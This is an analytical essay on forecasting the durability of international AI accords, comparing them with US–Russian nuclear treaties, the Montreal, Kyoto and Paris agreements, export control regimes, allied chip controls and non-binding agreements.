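A good argument for hand-picking cases is that few agreements resemble an AI accord, so most of a random sample would be irrelevant. Koremenos's sample, for example, includes a 1973 convention between France and Mauritius to protect investments. Whether that convention survived would probably tell us little about a deal between rival powers to limit AI training.

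Her own figures support this reply. An accord limiting training would give each side a reason to cheat and make it hard to see whether the other was cheating. Koremenos's coders found the second problem, which she calls uncertainty about behaviour, in 15% of the 145 agreements, so at most about 22 could have had both. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), an appendix to her book, explains that a random sample supports conclusions about a different population only if the cases available to sample are, for the question being asked, effectively a random subset of that population. Registered treaties are not a random subset of agreements between rivals about a strategic technology.

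Another defence is that most of these writers aren't estimating rates. Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where it differs from AI, because it supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals. Negotiators can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan the danger of locking in one country's lead, even if the case isn't typical. This is a fair defence of the literature, but it doesn't justify a forecaster calculating a percentage from its cases.

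The famous nuclear treaties are not necessarily the right cases. Hatz cites critics who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its dangers. If few agreements resemble an AI accord, a treaty about missile silos may not be one of them, and an obscure agreement on a commercial technology might be a closer match.

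A forecaster has good reason to limit the class to agreements relevant to AI, but not to the famous ones among them. The forecaster could write down the features that matter, such as rival parties, a temptation to cheat and a technology with civilian uses, and then include every agreement and formal negotiation that has them, however obscure. If the class had 22 cases, of which 15 succeeded (an invented figure), the success rate would be 68%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 84% because of chance alone. That range is wide, but a handful of famous treaties would give a wider one and add an unknown bias.

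## What does the record of arms control predict?

For a deal between two rival powers, the obvious reference class is the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which a forecaster can list in full, including the failures. The list below contains every agreement that only these two governments signed and that limited their nuclear weapons, the missiles that could carry them, or their defences against such missiles. It excludes arrangements for notifying each other of missile launches, as well as two 1970s treaties on the size of underground tests. Those two treaties have lasted long enough that including them would raise the typical lifetime.

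| Agreement | In force | Planned length | How it ended, and the stated reason | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (long-range missiles) | 1972–1977 | 5 years | Expired while talks on SALT II continued | 5.0 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Unlimited | US withdrew, citing missile threats from terrorists and "rogue states" | 29.7 |
| SALT II | Never (signed 1979) | To end of 1985 | US Senate shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 0 |
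| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Unlimited | US withdrew, citing a banned Russian missile | 31.2 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 years | Expired on schedule | 15.0 |
| START II | Never (signed 1993) | As long as START I | Russia abandoned it in 2002, after the US left the ABM Treaty | 0 |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | To end of 2012 | New START replaced it early | 7.7 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 10 years, plus one extension of up to 5 | Expired; the US wanted a deal that included China | 15.0 |

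The median life of the six agreements that entered into force is 15 years. Counting the two that did not as zero lowers the median to about 11 years.

The median doubles from 15 to about 30 years if a treaty replaced by a successor counts as surviving. START I, SORT and New START overlapped, so the two countries had a legal limit on long-range weapons continuously from December 1994 to February 2026, or 31.2 years. Treating those three as one agreement leaves four cases, of 5.0, 29.7, 31.2 and 31.2 years. A forecaster should use the 15-year median to estimate whether a particular accord will still be in force, and the 30-year median to estimate whether the two governments will still have some binding limit.

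Some accounts date the unbroken run of treaty limits from earlier. Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, saying that Russia and the United States had no treaty limiting strategic nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. That is true only if limits on missile defences count. SALT I expired in 1977, and no treaty limiting long-range offensive weapons entered into force until 1994. The two governments voluntarily kept to the SALT limits for part of that time, but the United States stopped in 1986.

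The six treaties were in force for about 104 years in total, and all six ended, which is a hazard rate of 5.8% a year. That is about 22 times the 0.26% annual rate at which multilateral treaties lose their first member. But only two of the six ended by withdrawal, a rate of 1.9% a year. The United States made both withdrawals, each about thirty years after the treaty entered into force.

These eight cases are not independent, so they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. Russia gave up START II because the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and each success probably made the next negotiation easier.

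Time in force can also overstate how long a treaty was fully carried out. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that New START let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Russia stopped allowing them in 2023 and also halted the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits. If New START is counted as ending in 2023, it lasted 12 years and the median falls to 13.5.

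### What followed New START

New START could be extended only once, and Joe Biden used that extension in 2021. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026).

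The news in the week New START expired, in early February 2026, was fairly encouraging. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators, meeting in the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to start new talks quickly and to restore dialogue between their militaries. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control podcasters Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

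By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five main nuclear powers had already made the same statement in 2022, in a text with stronger language on disarmament, and had held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As of the association's December issue, there were still no bilateral or multilateral negotiations.

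Governments are much quicker to announce talks than to start them. A forecaster who took the February announcements at face value would have given formal talks a high chance of starting within the year, but they had not started by the end of November.

A dispute over China, which was not a party to the treaty, ended New START. American officials said that a treaty with only one nuclear rival no longer made sense while China's arsenal was growing. China refused to join because its arsenal was still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An AI accord between the United States and China could run into the same difficulty if a third country caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a third country catching up as the representative case in which a signatory would want to leave.

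Although the caps lapsed, the United States and Russia still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). These include centres staffed around the clock, which the United States used on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that its defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. An AI incident channel resembles those centres far more than it resembles New START, so a forecaster who applied the 15-year median to it would be using the wrong reference class.

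### Multilateral treaties, and whether the NPT changed anything

| Treaty | In force since | Planned length | What happened, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing American hostility |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | 1992 | Unlimited | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023, citing NATO's enlargement; NATO members then suspended it |
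| Open Skies (observation flights) | 2002 | Unlimited | US left in 2020, citing Russian violations; Russia left in 2021, citing the American exit; other members remain |

Russia or the United States has left two of the three agreements. Neither has left the NPT, which does not require them to give up their weapons, although both promised to negotiate towards disarmament. If the NPT has averaged 150 members since 1970, its one withdrawal is a rate of about 0.012% per member per year, less than a tenth of Helfer's typical rate for multilateral treaties.

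That record shows that the NPT has survived, but it is harder to establish whether the treaty also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades of the treaty, and today there are nine. But the forecasts may have been wrong, and the states that joined may have been the ones that never wanted a bomb.

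Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed that second possibility in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to take on treaty commitments in general, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself made a difference.

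According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu think that the treaty gives states information about one another, which means they have more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics also help hold governments to it.

This is better evidence of effect than most arms control treaties have, but it isn't decisive. A government that signs nearly every treaty may still put off joining the NPT because it has a weapons programme, and the comparison would then credit the treaty with restraint that its members already had. Almost every state has now joined, so most of the useful comparisons come from the treaty's early decades. Earlier studies also had mixed results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on a table of 13 quantitative studies that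 Fuhrmann and Lupu compiled, and questions whether statistics can identify the effect at all.

### Forty-four attempts to regulate weapons

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) covers far more than nuclear weapons. Its summary table has 44 rows, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, with a verbal rating of how well each attempt worked. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. The table includes failures, and leaving those out is the worst fault of the usual short list of treaties.

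Three of the 44 have unknown outcomes. The other 41 fall into rough groups:

| Era | Attempts | Successful or largely so | Partly successful | Failed, short-lived or collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1868 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1868 to 1907 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| World wars and between | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cold War | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| After the Cold War | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 41 | 24 | 5 | 12 |

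The overall success rate is 59%, but it drops to 33% (4 of 12) for the period from 1868 through the Second World War. That period includes the turn of the twentieth century, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the closest analogy to AI. Governments were then trying to regulate aircraft, submarines and poison gas, which were military uses of general industrial technologies that were still changing. At The Hague in 1899 they banned gas delivered by projectile but not gas released from canisters, a loophole that Germany used in the First World War.

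The rows are not equal units. SALT I, SALT II, START, SORT and New START share one row, which is rated "successful" even though SALT II never entered into force and New START has since expired.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern with two conditions, desirability and feasibility. A ban is more desirable the more horrible or destabilising the weapon seems and the less military value it has. They consider military value the most important factor, which is why so many successful bans cover weapons that were not very useful. A ban is more feasible when the rule is clear, states are able to obey it and can see whether others do, and only a few states need to agree. Simple bans ("no gas") have generally done better than rules about when a weapon is allowed, such as those on submarines and bombing, which collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules worked between Washington and Moscow, partly because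 there were only two parties and the limits applied in peacetime. Under any of these rules, states hold back mainly because they fear that their rivals will respond in kind.

Nobody has tested these conditions on cases other than the ones Scharre and Lamberth used to find them. Scharre and Lamberth also rated the outcomes themselves, and knowing how a case ended can influence a judgment of whether its rule was "clear".

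Their conclusion that legal status has little or no bearing on success looks weaker on closer inspection. In their table, 4 of the 6 attempts without legal force were successful or largely so, compared with 20 of the 34 binding ones. But three of those six were tacit understandings, such as the American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs. Historians notice a tacit understanding when it holds, but a failed one usually looks like ordinary competition and so goes unrecorded.

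For AI, it is more useful to group the agreements by what they demanded. Four rows cover promises not to put weapons in places where hardly anyone wanted them: Antarctica, the moon, the seabed, and outer space (for weapons of mass destruction). Scharre and Lamberth rate all four successful. Five rows cover caps or bans on major weapons that rival powers already had or were building: the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the SALT-to-New START series, and Conventional Forces in Europe. None of the five still limits the powers that negotiated it.

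Of those five, the Washington Naval Treaty ran for about 13 years, Russia applied the European treaty for 15, and the other three held for around 30. Most forecasting questions about AI accords cover a much shorter period, so a forecaster who correctly expects a cap to fail eventually can still lose points by predicting that it will fail within three years.

### Does an AI accord belong in this class?

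The case for using arms control is strongest for an accord between the United States and China, because the two are rivals, the stakes are partly military, and no outside authority can punish a breach. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states in this position generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control. An accord between only these two countries may also be enough. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that China is the next closest state, so a deal between them would cover the most advanced systems for at least some time. Arms control also supplies most of the experience with verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War.

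It is less certain that governments would have the same motive to limit AI. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war made states accept intrusive inspections, and assumes that governments negotiating an AI limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Scharre and Lamberth observe that militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, which would make them reluctant to give it up.

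The main argument against using arms control treaties as the reference class is that they limited physical objects that governments owned. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and a president who agreed to a cut could order the armed forces to make it. Most of the leading AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies. The models are also software, and a weapon that uses one may look identical to a weapon that does not.

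Computer chips are a partial answer, because inspectors could count them. Finke's model agreement caps the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system, but Finke expects systems to keep improving under a fixed cap through better data and algorithms. Seven hundred missiles are roughly as dangerous in year ten as in year one, whereas a fixed amount of computing power would produce a more capable system every year. Negotiators would have to keep revising the cap, and each revision would be another chance for the deal to fail.

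The balance between the parties differs too. The Soviet Union was close to nuclear parity with the United States when it signed SALT I. China has refused nuclear limits as the smaller nuclear power, and no treaty limits both American and Chinese nuclear weapons. The US–Soviet record is therefore weak evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would sign an AI treaty, but better evidence about what would happen after they signed one.

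Even a nuclear cap that China accepted might not change much. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites Jeffrey Lewis's judgment that China would be unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A promise to stay under 700 would therefore require almost no change from China, and a forecaster could learn nothing from its compliance about how it would treat a limit that constrained it.

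Something similar may be true of the AI accord closest to traditional arms control. On 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The European Council on Foreign Relations' account of the nuclear language in the Shenzhen declaration, eight days later, mentions only the statement about nuclear war and the promised dialogue. If the three governments made this commitment, it would probably last, because none of them is eager to let software decide on a launch. It would then be more like the Antarctic and seabed bans than New START. But Scharre and Lamberth think rivals probably could not observe such a restriction, so its survival would be poor evidence of compliance.

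The six US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties provide a starting point for forecasting how long a binding US–China cap on AI would last once in force. All six lasted at least five years and four lasted at least ten. Laplace's rule, which keeps six successes out of six from implying certainty, gives an 88% chance of lasting at least five years and a 63% chance of lasting at least ten. The two treaties that ended before ten years had planned terms shorter than that, so 63% is too low for an accord with a longer term. But private ownership, uncountable software and a limit that needs constant revision would all make an AI cap less likely to last. The treaty record is no guide to how far to lower the estimates, because none of the six treaties had these problems to nearly the same degree.

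## What do environmental treaties and export controls predict?

An AI cap is harder to sustain than a missile cap partly because private companies own the technology and the rules need constant revision. Environmental treaties and export controls face both problems. Environmental treaties restrict chemicals and fuels that companies make, sell or burn, and export controls restrict machines and materials that companies want to ship abroad. In both fields, governments have had to keep rewriting the rules as products changed.

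### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. All 198 possible parties have joined, and together they have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

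One reason the Montreal Protocol held is that governments could measure what they had promised. The protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, which is much easier to count than the damage to the ozone layer. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) explains that each government reports its figures every year, and others can compare them with trade statistics and with scientists' measurements of the atmosphere. The paper argues that measurability made the deal politically possible. Three of its four authors work for Stardust Labs, a company developing traceable particles to cool the planet, so they have a commercial reason to stress measurement. The paper also includes a counterexample, the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force even though its monitoring network detected all six North Korean explosions.

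There were also few CFC producers, so governments had only a handful of companies to regulate or win over. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. The American company DuPont was the largest manufacturer, and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries was another major producer.

Those companies then found substitutes. DuPont at first dismissed the link between CFCs and ozone loss as speculative, but in 1986, after progress on safer chemicals, it backed an international freeze. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks public relations, the low profits on CFCs, and the chance to beat foreign rivals to the market for substitutes all played a part. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) holds that the protocol would not have worked without the substitutes.

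Members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with states that had not ratified it, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer gained little by moving there. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each obligation and, from 1991, money from a dedicated fund. Contributions to the fund had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023.

The protocol also partly solves the problem of caps going out of date. In 1987 industrialised countries promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but three years later the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000. When the parties speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list, the change applies automatically to every member, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. An AI accord could include a similar rule for tightening a limit on computing power. But the protocol lets a large majority outvote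 the rest as a last resort, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that for AI.

Adding new chemicals is slower, because each country has to ratify an amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the banned chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it.

Even the Montreal Protocol has trouble with cheating and funding. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which all members should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a similar gap between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and those that scientists infer from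 the atmosphere.

allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations that the treaty's technical panel estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to allAfrica. The total is 41% to 57% of the estimated need and 28% less than the $965 million for the previous three years. No country has left the treaty over this, but if the fund falls short, some poorer members may miss their HFC targets while remaining parties in good standing.

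### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Near-universal compliance with the Montreal Protocol may only mean that members wanted to do what they had promised. In the 1980s the EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, a ratio of 170 to 1. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the ratio would still have been 65 to 1. Sunstein concludes that it was in America's interest to comply whether or not anyone else did. He accepts that the EPA may have had a reason to favour large numbers, but his argument only requires that officials believed the estimates were roughly right.

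Many other countries also cut CFCs before the protocol required it, and by more. On this evidence the treaty looks shallow. The projections of ozone loss from the same period, which Sunstein also reports, suggest otherwise:

| Year | Loss with no controls | Loss if only the US made the cuts | Loss under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By 2050, American cuts alone would have prevented 5.3 of the 13.8 points of ozone loss that the Montreal Protocol was expected to prevent, or 38%. By 2100 the share drops to about 2%, because developing countries would have been producing most of the CFCs. So most of the treaty's long-run effect had to come from countries that saw little reason to cut on their own, and those countries received extra time and money.

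These figures probably exaggerate the protocol's effect. They rest on the assumption that no other country would have acted without a treaty, when several already had. Cheaper substitutes might also have eventually displaced CFCs in poorer countries. The protocol probably had a large effect, but its size can't be determined from the 99% reduction.

### Kyoto and Paris

The two main climate agreements did not have these advantages.

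| Treaty | In force since | Parties | Main obligation | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198 | Phase out listed chemicals on a schedule | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 192 | Emissions targets for 38 industrialised countries | Canada, 2012 |
| Paris Agreement | 2016 | 194 | Set and report on one's own target | US, 2020 and 2026 |

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required much more of its members and benefited them less. Influential American analyses suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every country complied, and the United States never ratified the treaty. China and India ratified it but had no emissions targets.

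Canada's Kyoto target was to bring its emissions 6% below their 1990 level, and it was on course to miss it by a wide margin. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, just before the end of the first target period. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada avoided this by leaving. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would instead have faced that treaty's trade ban.

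Of the 38 countries with Kyoto targets, all 36 that stayed in the treaty complied for 2008 to 2012 by its own accounting, although Sunstein had expected widespread noncompliance. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits, which the rules permitted. Emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had already collapsed with their economies in the early 1990s, so their targets required almost no further cuts. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

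The withdrawal rate here also depends on which parties are counted. Canada was one of 192 parties, so the rate over the life of the treaty is about 0.5%. Among the 37 parties that, like Canada, had both ratified and accepted a target, it is 2.7%. A forecaster who wants to know whether states stay in agreements that burden them should use the second figure.

Kyoto's second round, from 2013 to 2020, attracted fewer countries. Japan and Russia did not take new targets, and the amendment that set the targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

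Negotiators responded by asking for less. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and is legally required to submit it and report on it, but not to meet it. Governments often submit late, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new targets.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, rejoining in 2021 after the first exit. Two exits in roughly 1,900 party-years is about 0.1% per member per year, close to Helfer's typical rate of 0.14%. No other country had left by the time the second exit took effect. The remaining parties still meet, although Libnanews' *COP31* (2026) reports that November's conference in Antalya ended without the political pact its presidency wanted. They did adopt procedural decisions, including a timetable for reviewing climate finance.

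### Is Montreal typical?

The record of environmental treaties is reassuring about survival but offers little evidence of effect. Schmidt counted few exits from them, and Kyoto and Paris both still exist despite withdrawals. The meta-analysis by Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for environmental treaties on average, so Montreal seems to be an exception, although people usually cite it when they argue that AI can be governed.

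There is good reason to think the Montreal Protocol was exceptional. Magraw (2008), a lawyer replying to Sunstein, points out that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. CFCs were a small part of the economy, while nearly everything used fossil fuels.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose treaties with Montreal's advantages achieve their aims 90% of the time and other environmental treaties do so 15% of the time. If one in ten environmental treaties has those advantages, the base rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 22.5%. If half of them do, it is 52.5%. The forecast for an AI accord depends mostly on whether AI shares those advantages.

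AI resembles CFCs in some ways. A few companies build the most capable models, and they depend on chips that can be counted and that even fewer companies can make. But a powerful AI model has no substitute, unlike the CFCs in spray cans. Governments also expect to gain from AI, whereas American officials thought the benefits of giving up CFCs would be many times the costs.

That belief was partly a reaction to events. Negotiations had stalled through 1984. Then scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that grew to the size of the United States, and the politics changed within two years. A serious AI accident with an obvious cause might have a similar effect, and a forecaster could reasonably raise the chance of a Montreal-like accord after one. Without such an accident, AI looks closer to Kyoto on incentives but to Montreal on the number of companies to regulate. I would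 start with an estimate below the middle of the range above.

### Export control clubs

In an export control regime, a group of supplier countries agrees on a list of sensitive goods, and each government requires its own companies to get a licence before selling them abroad. The regime limits what outsiders can buy but doesn't restrict the members' own use of the goods.

| Regime | Operating | Members | Goods covered |
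|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950–1994 | 17 at the end | Arms and advanced technology for communist states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods |

None of the four export control regimes is a treaty, yet three are still operating. Together they have run for about 164 years with one ending, a hazard rate of 0.6% a year. One ending is very little evidence, so the true rate could be as high as about 3.4%, but even that is below the 5.8% rate for the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. CoCom ended because the Soviet bloc it was aimed at had disappeared, and Wassenaar replaced it two years later.

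An agreement's survival is a poor guide to whether its members apply the rules alike. CoCom was the strictest export control regime, since a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist state. But in the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

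The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Members normally sell nuclear technology only to non-nuclear states that accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India at the urging of the United States. China has sold reactors to Pakistan, claiming that a deal made before it joined the group covers the sales, but other members dispute this.

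Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to refuse almost all sales of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States failed to get the other members to agree to looser rules for slower drones, and adopted the looser rules alone.

Wassenaar is the weakest of the four. It has no inspectors or enforcement powers, and Wasil and colleagues explain that each state decides whether and how to carry out what it has agreed to. Members change the control lists by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used that rule to block updates, and other members have imposed new controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for it and some members would object.

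A regime can remain in force for decades while its most important rules come to be made elsewhere. A forecast should therefore give a very high probability to Wassenaar existing in 2030, and a much lower one to its members controlling the same AI chips in the same way.

### Chip controls among allies

The controls on chipmaking equipment show the same split among three close allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a wider understanding but never published its text. Japan's new rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

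The Dutch have since tightened their controls more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* (2025) describes new licence requirements from April 2025 for some measurement and inspection equipment. These requirements closely followed American policy.

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they refused, Washington could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would cover more of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and end servicing of those already in China.

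The Dutch trade minister lobbied in June against the MATCH Act, a US bill that would curb ASML's sales. He said that controls must happen "on a voluntary basis" (*Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, The Straits Times). By November his government had formally rejected the bill (*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, IO+, 2026), which Congress had not yet passed.

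ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cost it 14% to 15% of revenue. The Dutch also complain of uneven treatment, because Washington lets the American chip designer Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

After nearly four years, the understanding has survived and the EUV ban is intact, but the three governments still do not apply the same rules. The effect has been mixed. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and Huawei uses this type of machine to make AI chips, though at higher cost and with more defects.

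The probability that the Dutch will still block EUV sales to China at the end of 2028 is probably well above 90%, since they have done so for seven years through several governments. Full alignment with American rules is much less likely, unless Congress forces it. Forced alignment would count as a yes on a question about matching rules, but it would be little evidence of whether allies cooperate willingly.

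### Limits among rivals, denial by friends

Environmental treaties are the better reference class for an AI accord in which the parties restrain themselves, such as a US–China cap on training runs or a global ban on some dangerous use. Each party's companies bear the cost, and each party worries that the others will gain by cheating. Export control regimes fit an accord in which the United States and its allies agree to keep chips, chipmaking tools or the most capable models from other countries. Members compete for sales, but they broadly agree on which countries should not get the technology.

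Using the 0.6% hazard rate for a US–China cap would be a mistake. Some of these regimes include rivals, such as Russia and the United States in Wassenaar, but there the two have only promised to restrict sales to others, not to limit their own arsenals.

Members of the Montreal Protocol limited their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals and cut off trade in them with outsiders, who could end the ban by joining. An AI treaty could use access to advanced chips in the same way, because so few companies supply them. China currently cannot regain access by accepting limits on its AI systems, since the purpose of the chip controls is to keep it behind. The controls therefore give Beijing a reason to build its own supply, and the more it succeeds, the less a future treaty could offer it for joining.

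## How well do non-binding and US–China agreements hold?

Most AI accords are non-binding, and those with the most at stake involve the United States and China. Non-binding agreements on any subject and US–China agreements on subjects other than AI are therefore closer comparisons than treaties are.

Breaking a non-binding agreement does not violate international law or give the other side a legal right to a remedy. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) built the first databases of such agreements made by the United States. They gathered more than 3,000, including over 800 joint statements and communiqués, and sent freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies to find unpublished texts. They coded what the agreements contain but not whether governments kept them. Forecasters therefore cannot get a compliance rate from the largest collection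 of non-binding agreements and have to rely on much smaller studies.

### Why governments choose non-binding form

The main attraction of non-binding agreements is speed. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents have largely stopped asking for it. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama's about five a year, while Donald Trump's sent five in total in its first three and a half years. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wasn't a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

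A non-binding agreement needs no vote and little legal review. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department approves such texts by email and sometimes asks the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

Governments can also keep non-binding agreements secret. Until September 2023, no law required the US government to report or publish them. It must now report those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but not those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A forecaster who counted only published agreements could easily miss an AI incident channel run by the Pentagon.

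Non-binding agreements are also easier to leave, which appeals to a government that doubts it can keep its commitments. The Environmental Protection Agency makes most of its foreign agreements non-binding because Congress might cut the funding for them.

A Justice Department antitrust official described non-binding agreements as "trust-building exercises". His division tends to use them with countries such as China, India and Russia.

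These reasons make the two kinds of agreement hard to compare. If governments sign binding texts with partners they trust, on promises they expect to keep, binding agreements will have a better record even if legal form has no effect on compliance. There is also a bias in favor of non-binding agreements. Guzman and Meyer point out in *International Soft Law* that governments may use them for simple coordination problems, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. Nobody has a reason to cheat on an agreed radio frequency, for example, so compliance would be high whether or not the agreement was binding.

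### Does legal form change compliance?

Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* sets out the case that binding status matters. A state that violates a treaty risks more damage to its reputation than one that breaks a political promise. Treaties also shape the routines of government departments and strengthen domestic campaigners, and courts can sometimes apply them.

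However, governments seldom go to court to enforce agreements, whether binding or not. Bradley and colleagues note that compliance with both kinds depends on self-interest, reciprocity and reputation. The 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban had no legal force, but Joe Biden argued that the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if they had stayed past the withdrawal deadline.

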